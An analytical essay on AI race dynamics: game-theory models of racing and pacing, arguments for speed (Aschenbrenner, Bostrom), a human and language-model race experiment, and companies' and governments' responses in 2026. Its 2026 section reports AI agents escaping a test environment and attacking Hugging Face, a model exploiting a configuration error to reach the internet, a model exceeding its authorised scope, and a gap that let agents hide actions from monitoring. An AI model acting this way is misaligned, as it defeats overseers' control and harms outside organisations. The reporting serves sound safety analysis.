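Whether AI companies can respond to each other in time depends partly on what they are racing for. The companies release new models every few months and watch one another closely, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fairly well. But a threat to race in response is useless once the rival has won. If the last step to AGI gave one developer permanent dominance, restraint could hold for years and then collapse near the end. Tan expects something like this even with good monitoring. Rivals who know that nobody is close to AGI can be careful, but one that sees the other about to win may rush to deploy an unsafe system.

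He suggests sharing the prize to remove the reason for that final sprint. In the example with a catastrophe costing 100, the loser would have to be guaranteed 40 percent of the prize for the rivals to deploy only when it was in their joint interest. He also considers requiring a deposit that a rival would forfeit by deploying an uncertified system. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice what the catastrophe would cost each rival, and he concedes that nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe.

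### Bargains between a leader and a laggard

A promise to share the prize works only if rivals trust the winner to keep it. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper from 2022, Stafford and Trager ask what a leading country could offer a laggard to stay out of the race. Regular payments would fail because the leader would have no reason to continue them once the laggard could no longer compete, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. A single large payment would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

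Sharing technology works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race if the leader breaks its promise. The leader shares discoveries it has already tested, so the laggard also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. Neither country needs to monitor the other perfectly.

The bargain between the leader and the laggard depends on the gap between them. When being first is very valuable and smaller advances in AI also bring large benefits, the leader has a reason to share only if the laggard is close enough to threaten a race. Sometimes the gap can also be too small, presumably because a laggard that has almost caught up has too good a chance of winning to give up. When smaller advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind can be persuaded not to compete.

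Stafford and Trager's model for such a bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries give up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances with nuclear powers explain part of this, and critics worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology. This problem could be worse for AI, since a discovery that improves a harmless commercial model may also help the laggard develop the dangerous system it promised not to build.

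## The arguments for moving fast

Stafford and Trager look for bargains that would keep a laggard out of the race, but many people don't want AI development to slow down at all. Their arguments support two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that getting advanced AI soon is worth a given risk of catastrophe. The other is that competing to be first is a good way to get it. Someone may think their country has to win the race while wishing it had never begun, and someone else may want advanced AI soon but oppose racing to build it.

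### If the alternative is a Chinese victory

The general fears that somebody worse would otherwise win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed an Iraqi army of similar size in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq at least 20,000. If technology advanced as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. The leader might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

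Aschenbrenner thought China could compete because it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and it could steal the algorithms it needed from poorly protected American labs. He argued that a Chinese victory might be permanent, since a dictator with obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt. He called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country could break it secretly, and a lead of a few months in AI might be decisive. Under the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, neither superpower could gain much by cheating because both kept thousands of warheads.

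Aschenbrenner considers a close race the most dangerous situation of all. He wants democracies to be about two years ahead, so that they could stop for six months at a critical moment to make their systems safer. A two-month lead would leave no time for such a pause. Once China could see that it would lose, the United States could offer to share the benefits of superintelligence if China accepted safety rules. Building faster serves this plan only if it widens the lead. If China can copy each American advance, faster American progress speeds up both countries, which is why Aschenbrenner insists on much tighter security at the labs.

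When the work appeared, Lawfare noted that he was already raising money for a fund based on its thesis, but his critics have responded to the argument itself.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts his premises and argues that they make racing self-defeating. If the first country with superintelligence will dominate all the others, its rivals have good reason to attack its data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. If the project leaks, as the Manhattan Project did, rivals can keep up. A system able to overpower every army could also overpower the country that built it, if that country lost control. Even a system that obeyed orders would give the few people in charge the means to stage a coup, so an American victory might not protect American democracy.

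Aschenbrenner agrees that countries would have strong incentives to strike first. He could answer that American restraint removes none of these dangers if China builds the system instead.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether winning the race would bring dominance. Very advanced AI might defeat a country with only today's systems, but not one whose AI is slightly worse than the winner's. The winner would then need a large lead, which rivals could erase by stealing the model or sabotaging data centres. Aschenbrenner thinks self-improving AI could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid change would also make it more likely that nobody controls the result.

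Nuclear weapons might also limit the winner's power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and his co-authors cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence could struggle to overcome countermeasures protecting nuclear forces. They add that a country that wrongly feared losing its weapons might still be quick to fire them in a crisis. They also cite Sarah Kreps, who has argued instead that developing AGI faster could make the strategic balance more stable.

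Much depends on whether one country's restraint would affect the other's. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other will. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth

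2p + (1 − p)

Restraint is therefore better if p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This threshold is low because of the assumption that a lone racer gains little. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, p would have to be above 50 percent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a country a payoff of 3 if both it and its rival hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. With these payoffs, racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. They nevertheless conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

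Their case therefore also depends on the argument that racing by one country makes its rival more likely to race. Suppose American restraint would bring an 80 percent chance of Chinese restraint. With their illustrative payoffs, holding back is better only if American racing would cut that chance to below 70 percent. They take no position on how to deal with a rival that is certain to race. That is close to the case Aschenbrenner cares about most, since he thinks the United States should assume it faces an all-out Chinese effort.

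### The cost of waiting

Even without rivals, there is an argument for moving fast, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, considers this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The patient must decide whether, and when, to have the operation. A better surgeon may become available later, but the patient may die first.

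His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without it. With it, people might keep the annual death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

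(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true if x is below about 97 percent. This cutoff depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

In practice, people could also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Bostrom's next model has three inputs: the annual death rate before superintelligence, m₀, which is 1/40; the death rate after a successful launch, m₁, which is 1/1,400; and the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, r. The average person's life expectancy is highest if the launch happens as soon as the risk has fallen to

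(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. The best time to launch is then 9.4 years from now, when the risk has fallen to 19 percent. Waiting another year would cut the risk by only about two more percentage points, which would no longer make up for the people who would die in the meantime.

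Bostrom's formula gives the following waiting times.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the model, launching at once is often best when safety improves very slowly, because waiting does little to reduce the danger. The best wait is also short if safety improves very fast, since the danger soon falls.

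Other assumptions change the answer moderately. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years. Risk aversion also lengthens the wait. As Bostrom points out, few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them. Effective treatments for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence could justify much longer delays. By contrast, people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch.

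Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test the real system and use it to help. In many of his scenarios, he therefore favours a pause of a few months or years at that point, before full deployment.

He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He also sets aside exotic questions such as the moral status of digital minds, and says his results do not on their own support any particular policy. In a 2003 paper that did count future generations, he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

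In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's restriction to living people, since many of them care what happens to humanity after their own deaths. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom does not discuss. He suspects the caveats let Bostrom promote speed while denying that he recommends it.

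The last complaint is partly fair, because in his conclusion Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate comparison without repeating his caveat that it might not be if future generations counted. Consent is a harder problem here than in a hospital, because everyone must undergo this operation if anyone does. A healthy majority that refused would also be refusing for dying people who would have accepted.

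The 97 percent cutoff can fall sharply if people also care about humanity's future. If they valued humanity's survival as much as another 1,400 years of their own lives, and humanity would survive without superintelligence, the cutoff would be 49 percent. The model treats death as the worst outcome, so the cutoff would fall further if a failed launch could leave people alive but in permanent misery.

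Even someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions could oppose a race. Suppose racing would produce superintelligence today with a 20 percent risk, while cooperation would produce it in two years with a 10 percent risk. The average person could expect about 1,120 more years of life from the race and 1,200 from cooperation. The two-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk below about 16 percent.

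Racing also makes it harder to follow Bostrom's advice to pause before deployment. He suggests that the leading developer could use its lead for extra safety work, but thinks the lead is currently only a few months. A developer that hurries to reach AGI may have too little lead to pause when it gets there.

### Staying at the frontier

Some people who worry about AI still want to build the most powerful systems because they think safety research depends on having such systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace this argument to the plans of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic has long used it to justify developing frontier models. Methods that work on a weak model may fail on a stronger one, so researchers need strong models to study. Strong models could also do some of the research. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated safety researcher and use it to make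 more powerful systems safe.

Moving fast leaves less time for this work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it. A supporter could answer that better models do more research per month, so less time might be enough. But some protections, such as legislation and international agreements, depend on people debating and accepting them, and AI can't speed that up indefinitely.

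Research is also of limited use to a developer that feels it must keep racing and so cannot act on the findings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's distinction between the level of capability a developer knows how to handle safely and the level its systems have actually reached. If tests show that its systems are about to exceed the safe level, the developer needs to be able to stop.

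At most, this argument shows that safety researchers need access to the best models. They don't have to work for a company that is trying to be first. An outside group such as METR can also study these models, but only with a company's permission, whereas the company can study its own models whenever it likes.

Supporters also argue that a careful company at the frontier could set standards that others copy and advise governments that would ignore a company with weaker models. If it withdrew, a less careful one might take its place. The careful company reduces the danger if it takes a place that a reckless one would otherwise have filled, but it may increase the danger if it only adds another competitor, as happens in most of the race models.

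A company in the lead may also not do the safety work that was supposed to justify its lead. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by 2023 to the team responsible for its automated researcher. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports, broke the promise.

### Computing power stored up during a pause

A pause could make later progress more sudden. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year, and developers stop training larger models for three years. When they resume, they can immediately use eight times as much computing power. Without the pause, they would have reached that level in three steps, with time to notice problems after each one.

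Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this kind of reserve a "computing overhang" in 2012. In 2023, Sam Altman used the idea to argue that reaching AGI sooner could make the transition more gradual. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire. He adds that society would miss the chance to adapt to weaker systems, and that a long enough pause might end with ordinary computers able to run a dangerous model, making the model almost impossible to control.

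The size of the reserve depends on how the pause works. Companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy chips, so computing power would probably grow more slowly. Governments could also limit how quickly developers scaled up afterwards. If computing power doubled every year, a six-month pause would leave developers with only about 41 percent more than when they stopped. Pacing avoids most of the problem because developers gradually put additional computing power to use.

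Better algorithms are harder to restrain. Dan Hendrycks and others have proposed that countries deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers manage without the largest data centres, which are the easiest targets. They still think a temporary delay could be useful if people spent it improving safety.

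Moving fast also builds up computing power, because successful AI products attract investment that pays for more chips and data centres. If somebody then discovers a much better algorithm, developers can immediately run it on all that hardware. Moving fast therefore does not remove the risk of a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

### Who gains from restrictions, and who can enforce them

In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused some AI executives of supporting regulation because it would protect them from competition. A large company can pay for audits, licences and lawyers that a start-up cannot afford, and rules against publishing powerful models would hurt developers who give their models away. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he had a financial interest in opposing such rules.

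A rule can benefit large companies and still be necessary. Large companies can also afford drug approval more easily than small ones, but patients still need protection from dangerous drugs. Lawmakers can reduce the burden on start-ups by applying a rule only to the most powerful models. Leading companies also sometimes oppose restrictions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of OpenAI, which opposed limits on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would weaken the United States in its race with China.

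If regulation did reduce the number of leading developers, it might make a race less dangerous. But it would also concentrate power, which is one of the dangers Katzke and Futerman see in a race. Supporters of regulation have to weigh these effects even if every executive's motives are pure.

Some opponents of restrictions think nobody could enforce them. Aschenbrenner makes this argument about treaties, and Bostrom extends it to pauses in general. Development might move to less cooperative countries or to secret programmes, and an exemption for national security might push it into the military. Bostrom also fears that enforcement strong enough to prevent this might require an oppressive system of control, or that a temporary pause might become permanent because people kept finding reasons to wait.

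Katzke and Futerman think countries could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, because a project on that scale would need huge amounts of electricity, specialised chips and many researchers, all of which a rival could monitor. Aschenbrenner's own view that American labs are easy to spy on partly supports them. If he is right, the United States would struggle to hide a project from China, though China might still be able to hide one from the United States.

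They also argue that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This is less convincing, since companies now train their most powerful general-purpose models for public sale and could use the same data centres to develop superintelligence. An inspector could count the chips in a building and measure its electricity use, but would still need to find out what the chips were computing.

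## What people and companies have done under competitive pressure

Countries need treaties and inspectors to stop a race only if rivals neglect safety when they compete. Most of the evidence that they do is theoretical so far. Researchers have recently tested the idea on volunteers playing a simple game, and the AI companies' behaviour in 2026 provides messier evidence.

### A race between paired strangers

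*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes an online experiment in which pairs of strangers played rival companies in a technological race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival chose. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

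A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything she had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback. Losers kept the points from their rounds and faced no risk of a setback.

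The rules imply the following expected points for a player in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe round against a rival who always chooses Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Even at the highest risk, a player could beat a careful rival by choosing Unsafe once. But if both players chose Unsafe in every round, they would lose almost everything. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, there was no such dilemma, because two reckless players did slightly better than two careful ones.

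Before collecting any data, the researchers registered two predictions: players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and players' taste for risk, measured with a gamble before the race, would influence their choices. Instead, after the first round, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at either risk level, and their choices in the gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

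The researchers added the 10 percent version later because the first results did not fit their theoretical model. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for the players' backgrounds. The three groups played on different dates and differed in makeup. For example, South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and only 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

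### Copying and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. Patterns found this way need to be confirmed in new data, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some that arose by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. In the researchers' preregistered statistical model, though, the link was weaker and just short of statistical significance.

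The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is even weaker, although the paper's title refers to this claim. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the full analysis and not significant (p = 0.113) in the other. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

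If the effect is real, it might not come from fear of losing. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points in every remaining round without risk.

The players also influenced each other from the first round, which makes it hard to separate one player's effect from the other's. A computer-controlled rival with randomly assigned moves would give a clearer test of copying. Since every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show that competition made anybody less careful. That would require a comparison with people who faced the same risks and rewards without a rival.

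Unsafe choices in this game also endangered only the player who made them, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm careful developers too. Shared harm might make people more reckless, because each bears only part of the damage they cause, or more careful, because they do not want to hurt others. The experiment does show that many people will gamble with their own winnings. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything, although the winnings were only a few pounds.

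Han had funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development. This is a reason to check the paper's interpretation, but the paper reports its failed predictions in the abstract, which a researcher with a stake in the result would have reason to avoid.

### Language models in the same race

For *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026) had language models play the game. Fernández Domingos and Han were on the team, so this was not an independent check on their work. The models behaved so differently from one another that a single figure for "AI behaviour" would be misleading.

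| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its choices followed a different pattern. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice but one of the worst predictors of the model's. People also differed from one another more than repeated runs of the same model did. When the team sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people had produced all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's runs fell into two. Without added instructions about character, Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high.

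When models were told they were playing the most risk-seeking type of executive instead of the most cautious, their share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured risk preferences had almost no relation to how they played. A model that races recklessly may therefore be responding to how its instructions describe its role.

It may also have lost track of the game. The team tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but was right only 22 percent of the time about how a move changed the state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game better, since most are newer, but the team did not give them this test.

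A player's position in the race is partly a result of how recklessly they play, which can hide any effect of position on recklessness. This helps to explain why the human evidence on falling behind is hard to interpret. Without any description of its character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last than when it was leading in races with three to five players. With a risk-seeking description, it chose Unsafe more often when it was leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that the second pattern arises because Unsafe moves are faster, so players who choose them often end up in front. The same could be true of people, among whom winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

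### A promise that depends on the competition

Companies face much larger stakes than volunteers in experiments do, but nobody controls the conditions in which companies decide. The clearest sign of competitive pressure in 2026 was a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that, under a revision that took effect in February, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

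The new condition resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic then called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, the first leading developer to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Refusing to stop alone while asking for everyone to stop together is how a company caught in a race would behave.

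A company with other motives might also have revised its policy as Anthropic did. Anthropic argues for staying at the frontier, so its leaders could think a lone pause pointless even if they would lose nothing by it. A company that never wanted to stop would also find it convenient to support a pause that depends on everybody else. The revision shows what Anthropic would do in some future case, but not that the old policy had already required it to stop.

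### The pauses

A few months later, companies did stop some of their work, without any agreement that their rivals would do the same. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Anthropic disclosed its own restrictions at the end of the month.

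| What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, summer | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run, summer | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, summer | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI's training of its most advanced models, 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
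| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still on hold on 18 November |

These decisions count against the strongest version of the race argument, that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. If those statements are accurate, OpenAI gave up some speed for safety, which is the trade-off that the race models describe.

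But the models predict only that rivals will take fewer precautions than they would choose together, not that they will take none. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the first was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, 16 days after announcing that pause.

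The second pause began when a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported. When training resumed, the company's most advanced models no longer had live internet access. OpenAI also made such attacks part of the safety case it uses to decide whether training can go ahead, according to a statement in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). That change could slow later models too, so the total delay may be longer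 than 11 days.

Most of this information comes from OpenAI itself, which has an interest in looking careful. Outsiders have checked part of it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

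The kind of danger also matters. An AI company whose agents break into other firms risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of its customers. Much of that harm falls on the company that took the risk, as the setback did in the experiment, so even a purely selfish developer would want to avoid it. The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to press reports. Few businesses would want to give such a model access to their systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the decision to hold the model back as an example of pacing. It may be one, but the company was also choosing not to sell a faulty product. A danger that fell almost entirely on other people would be a better test of the race argument.

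### Petitions and pledges

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

The employees who signed the petition know their employers better than outsiders do, so their testimony is useful. But their claim is also comfortable for them to believe, because it gives someone who fears the technology a reason to keep working on it. According to Axios, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording, so it was not simply a protest against management.

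Some insiders were harsher. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were racing to build systems that people might be unable to control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports these warnings along with a complaint from Alex Bores, a New York legislator, that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI might have objected to the details of those bills while supporting regulation in general. But a company that only wanted relief from competitive pressure should welcome a rule that also applies to its rivals.

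On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Players in the experiment tended to copy a rival's unsafe choices, but OpenAI's promise suggests that imitation can also favour safety.

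However, evaluators do not slow a company down much, so the pledge was easy to match. Neither company made a similar promise about the second step, which could have made it fall behind in the race. By November, according to METR's report, Anthropic had sped up instead.

In the White House accord that followed on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. If all six comply, paying for audits won't put any of them behind the others, which removes one disadvantage of acting alone. But no court can enforce the accord, and it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

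Axios' *First look* reported that the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States, China and other powers. Under the plan, several companies in several countries would advance slowly and show outsiders everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This openness would let rivals check whether the others were keeping to the agreement, but it would also help them catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, conceded that the audience is "probably not going to listen".

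### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Later that month, the American and Chinese governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

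Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and let each side warn the other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims would require either country to slow down.

After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither government put this in a written statement. At a summit in the same city, Trump said he opposed any international regulation that would "control or stifle" superintelligence.

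The talks are weak evidence that rival powers can restrain each other. Both sides benefit from keeping a human in charge of weapons and from learning early about an accident, whatever they believe about the race, so neither gives up much by agreeing to these points. A channel for reporting incidents might still help later, because governments that have exchanged honest warnings have some reason to believe each other on harder issues.

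### Separating competition from everything else

Competition was only one of several pressures on AI companies in 2026. Their models became better at hacking, their agents attacked real organisations, their employees signed petitions and governments became interested. OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their training in the summer, but both had also found that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Each could have been reacting to its own accidents rather than to the other company. The experiment has the same difficulty, because two players who behave alike may not be copying each other.

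The public record is also incomplete in a way that makes the companies look better, because developers have good reason to announce a pause in training and to keep quiet about a shortened safety test. Employees who resign in protest reveal some of what is missing, but they are a small and unusual group.

The effect of competition would be easier to see if competitive pressure on a company changed while the danger of its models stayed the same. This could happen if a leading developer suddenly went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If its closest rivals then spent longer testing their next models, while companies in other parts of the market did not, competition would be the most likely explanation. Researchers could prepare for this by recording how many days each company spends testing each model before release and how many problems it leaves unfixed. The outside evaluators whom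 Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would be well placed to collect those figures, provided the companies let them publish.

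## How biased beliefs affect the choice between racing and slowing

A company responds to the competition its leaders think they face. If they believe a rival is three months behind when it is two years behind, they will hurry unnecessarily. The choice between racing and slowing depends on at least five beliefs: when AGI will arrive, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, how close the rival is, whether the rival would also slow down, and whether the company's own restraint would make any difference.

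### Convenient answers

| Belief | Convenient for a developer | Convenient for an advocate of a pause | Convenient for a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AGI arrives | Soon enough to attract investors | Soon enough to make a pause urgent | After the next election |
| Chance of catastrophe | Low, at least with its own safety methods | High | Low |
| Distance of the rival | Close behind | Far behind | Close, if it wants to spend more on defence |
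| Whether the rival would slow down | No | Yes | No, which spares it difficult talks |
| Whether restraint would matter | No | Yes | No |

A convenient belief may still be true, and which belief is convenient can depend on the audience. For example, a company might want officials to think its rival is close, but want investors to think the rival is far behind.

AI developers and pause advocates both gain from forecasts that AGI will arrive early, but they want opposite answers to the other four questions. Proof that AGI forecasts are too early would therefore embarrass both sides without settling which is right about strategy.

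### One timeline, two strategies

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both expect AGI within a few years, but he wants the United States to win the race and the project wants to slow it down. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* summarises the two endings of the project's scenario, *AI 2027*. In "Slowdown", safety rules lead to a beneficial AGI, while in "Race", developers carry on for fear of losing to China and the AI takes over. The date is much the same in both endings, but people respond differently to the danger and to the rival.

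A forecast that AGI is far off doesn't necessarily favour slowing down. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI was near and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first, so they tried to deny China advanced chips. Under President Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". His colleagues still wanted to win the race, but by selling American technology to as many countries as possible.

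The date AGI arrives affects which plans are feasible. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate is little use if AGI is two years away. People may give up on a treaty that could have worked if they wrongly expect AGI in two years, or start negotiating too late if they wrongly expect it in thirty.

### Misjudging the danger

Firms that underestimate the hazard may race when pacing would be more profitable. In the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard above the safety threshold. In an example with invented numbers, the firms do better by pacing if this hazard is more than 2 percent a year. If it is 3 percent but both firms believe it is 1 percent, they race, expecting their future profits to be worth about 33 years of current profit. Those profits are actually worth 20 years of current profit, and pacing would have given them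 25.

Overestimating the hazard costs the firms more than underestimating it. If the hazard is 1 percent but they believe it is 3 percent, and they trust each other enough to pace, they get 25 years of profit instead of 33. Shareholders therefore have more reason to worry about exaggerated fear. Everyone else has more reason to worry about complacency, because firms that race at a true hazard of 3 percent have a 45 percent chance of causing a disaster within 20 years, while firms that pace along the threshold have no chance of causing one in this model.

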